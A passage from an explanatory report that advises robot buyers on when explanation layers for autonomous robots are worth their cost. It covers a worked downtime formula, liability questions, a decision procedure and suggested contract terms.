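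A vehicle can have a good average crash rate and still have a serious weakness at construction zones, because such zones make up a small part of the miles driven. The cart's surrogate similarly scored 98% overall but only 60% on emergency stops. Buyers who rely on a supplier's safety statistics should therefore ask for separate figures for each type of situation, including rare ones.

The department had allowed the cars on freeways before and restricted them because of what they did, so the ban is weak evidence that regulators reject robots for being opaque. According to Potter, the department now wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can meet that demand with tests, but a well-written explanation of each incident would not be enough.

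Explanations do matter to the repair, because a car that failed to detect the closure needs a different fix from one that detected it and drove in anyway. Waymo can look inside its own software to find out which fault occurred, so it needs no model-agnostic layer. Even with that access, the repair proved difficult. The company had already paused freeway trips in May 2026, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed service later in the year, but the incursions came back.

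### What explanations add to other safeguards

A safety-rated stop, one built and certified to work even if a component fails, protects people whether or not anyone knows the reason for it. When somebody crosses a light curtain, the robot has to stop, and delaying the stop to explain it would make the robot less safe. The reason is useful afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to restart. For most of these stops, a message such as "light curtain 3 interrupted" is enough. Stops triggered by the autonomy software's own decisions are harder to explain.

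Testers can use explanations to find cases to try, as with the high-visibility vests. But a buyer with a limited budget should pay for more staged events first, because the explanations must also be checked against such events.

A monitoring program can raise an alarm when a motor runs hot or a robot stops more often than usual. An explanation layer could also identify the conditions those extra stops share. If 18 of 20 stops occurred beside the same loading door in the afternoon, a maintenance engineer might suspect low-angle sunlight. A simple table of stops by place and time would show the same pattern, without the risk of a made-up cause.

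An incident report depends mainly on data from the recorder. An explanation can suggest a cause for the engineers to check, but the report should present that cause as a hypothesis until someone reproduces the fault.

### What an explanation layer costs

The most visible burden of explanations is the engineering work. Someone has to choose the features, collect the data, write or check the texts, test them against the robot and refit everything after updates. Wrong explanations add less obvious work by sending people to the wrong component.

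Suppose a production cell stops $n$ times a month for no obvious reason, and each idle minute costs $c$. A correct explanation saves $s$ minutes, a wrong one wastes $w$, and a share $q$ of the explanations are wrong. With monthly maintenance of $m$, the monthly benefit is

$$n\,c\,\bigl[(1-q)s - qw\bigr] - m$$

If robots stop 20 times a month and each minute of downtime costs €50, the value of explanations depends on how often they are right. If a correct explanation saves 8 minutes, a wrong one wastes 40, and one in ten is wrong, the average saving is 3.2 minutes per stop, or €3,200 a month. An explanation layer that costs €48,000 to build and €1,200 a month to maintain would then pay for itself in two years.

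These numbers are invented, but the error rate would matter a great deal in any real case. In this example, even a free explanation layer wastes more time than it saves if more than one explanation in six is wrong. HEXAR's explanations were inaccurate 7% of the time, so they would be well worth having. The single language model in the same test was inaccurate 34% of the time, and using it would lose more than eight minutes per stop.

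For a remote robot, the network connection can be the tightest limit on explanations. Kube and colleagues note that mobile and remote robots need to keep network traffic to a minimum. At 1,000 bits per second, a 40-word explanation takes about two seconds to send, while a one-megabyte log takes over two hours, so it makes sense to compute the explanation on board, send the text and keep the log for later. If the explanations use templates, a robotic vessel can send a number, and software on shore can fill in the sentence.

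Computing explanations on board can add to a robot's cost and power use. Kube and colleagues list a small computing module that costs $249 and draws up to 25 watts, about a tenth of what a typical cobot uses. A desktop graphics card of the kind common in research draws up to 575 watts, more than twice what the cobot uses. A template or a small decision tree needs neither device, but a language model or thousands of SHAP queries could use power and processing time that the robot needs.

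Manufacturers may also object because they want to protect trade secrets. A model-agnostic layer doesn't expose source code, but a good surrogate partly copies the policy, and a competitor could learn from it. One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that hardware is now largely the same across the industry and that companies differ in their interfaces. Another said that suppliers do not want to standardise. Buyers will probably meet similar resistance if they ask to run unrestricted test queries. The manufacturer could run the queries itself, but the buyer could not rely on the manufacturer's answers after an accident.

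Liability for a wrong explanation is harder to price. Suppose a screen reports a dirty sensor, an operator cleans it and restarts the arm, and a failing brake injures someone. The supplier of the explanation layer may blame the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer may reply that it never approved the layer. The employer, however, had told operators to use it. Similar confusion arose when robot arms were first sold as "safe". Many buyers did not realise that integrators still had to certify the complete application, as one robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues.

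### A decision procedure for buyers

A buyer can settle most cases with a few questions, asked in this order:

1. **Does a law, a certifier or an insurer require explanations for this machine?** If so, the remaining questions only affect how good they need to be.
2. **What would someone do differently after reading one?** If nobody can name a decision, such as whether to restart, recall or repair the robot, the buyer should not pay for a layer.
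3. **Would a fault code, a log or a live camera view support that decision equally well?** These are cheaper and less likely to mislead.
4. **Can the person check the explanation in the time available?** If not, it should not be the basis for a decision that affects safety.
5. **Does the expected saving exceed the cost, including the cost of wrong explanations?** The buyer's own records of stops and overrides give better estimates than a supplier's brochure.
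6. **Does a trial confirm it?** A few months on one robot or one line will usually be enough to see whether diagnosis gets faster, though not to detect rare accidents.

Applied to common cases, the procedure leads to quite different purchases.

| Robot | What to require |
|---|---|
| Fenced arm with a fixed program | Safety-rated stops, fault codes and logs |
| Warehouse carts | Status data and logs, with explanations only if unexplained stops are frequent and costly |
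| Arm with a learned controller beside people | An independent safety stop, tests by situation, and explanations for unexpected moves and for maintenance |
| Inspection vessel far from shore | Explanations of unplanned changes, plus a protected recorder |
| Learned camera system that itself keeps people safe | Test results for each condition, with attribution as an aid to the testers |

The case for explanations is strongest for the vessel and weakest for the fenced arm. The vessel's operator has to decide whether to recall it without being able to go and look, and a needless abort may lose a day's survey.

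If the buyer does want a layer, the contract needs several terms beyond the records, acceptance tests and update notices that any autonomous robot calls for:

- **Access.** The manufacturer permits test queries and a surrogate model for explanation, testing and accident investigation. In return, the buyer keeps both confidential.
- **Accuracy.** The supplier of the layer guarantees a maximum share of wrong explanations for stops and other unplanned changes, measured separately from routine operation. Part of the payment depends on it.
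- **Updates.** The contract sets how many days the supplier has to refit and retest the layer after new robot software, and who pays.
- **Independence.** The robot and all its safety functions work normally when the layer is off.
- **Liability.** The companies agree who bears the loss if someone acts on a wrong explanation, and the instructions list the decisions that operators must not base on explanations alone. Such an agreement generally cannot remove the companies' duties to an injured person.
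- **Exit.** The buyer can cancel the layer without cancelling the robot if a review after six months finds no benefit, and it keeps the logs in a format that another supplier can read.
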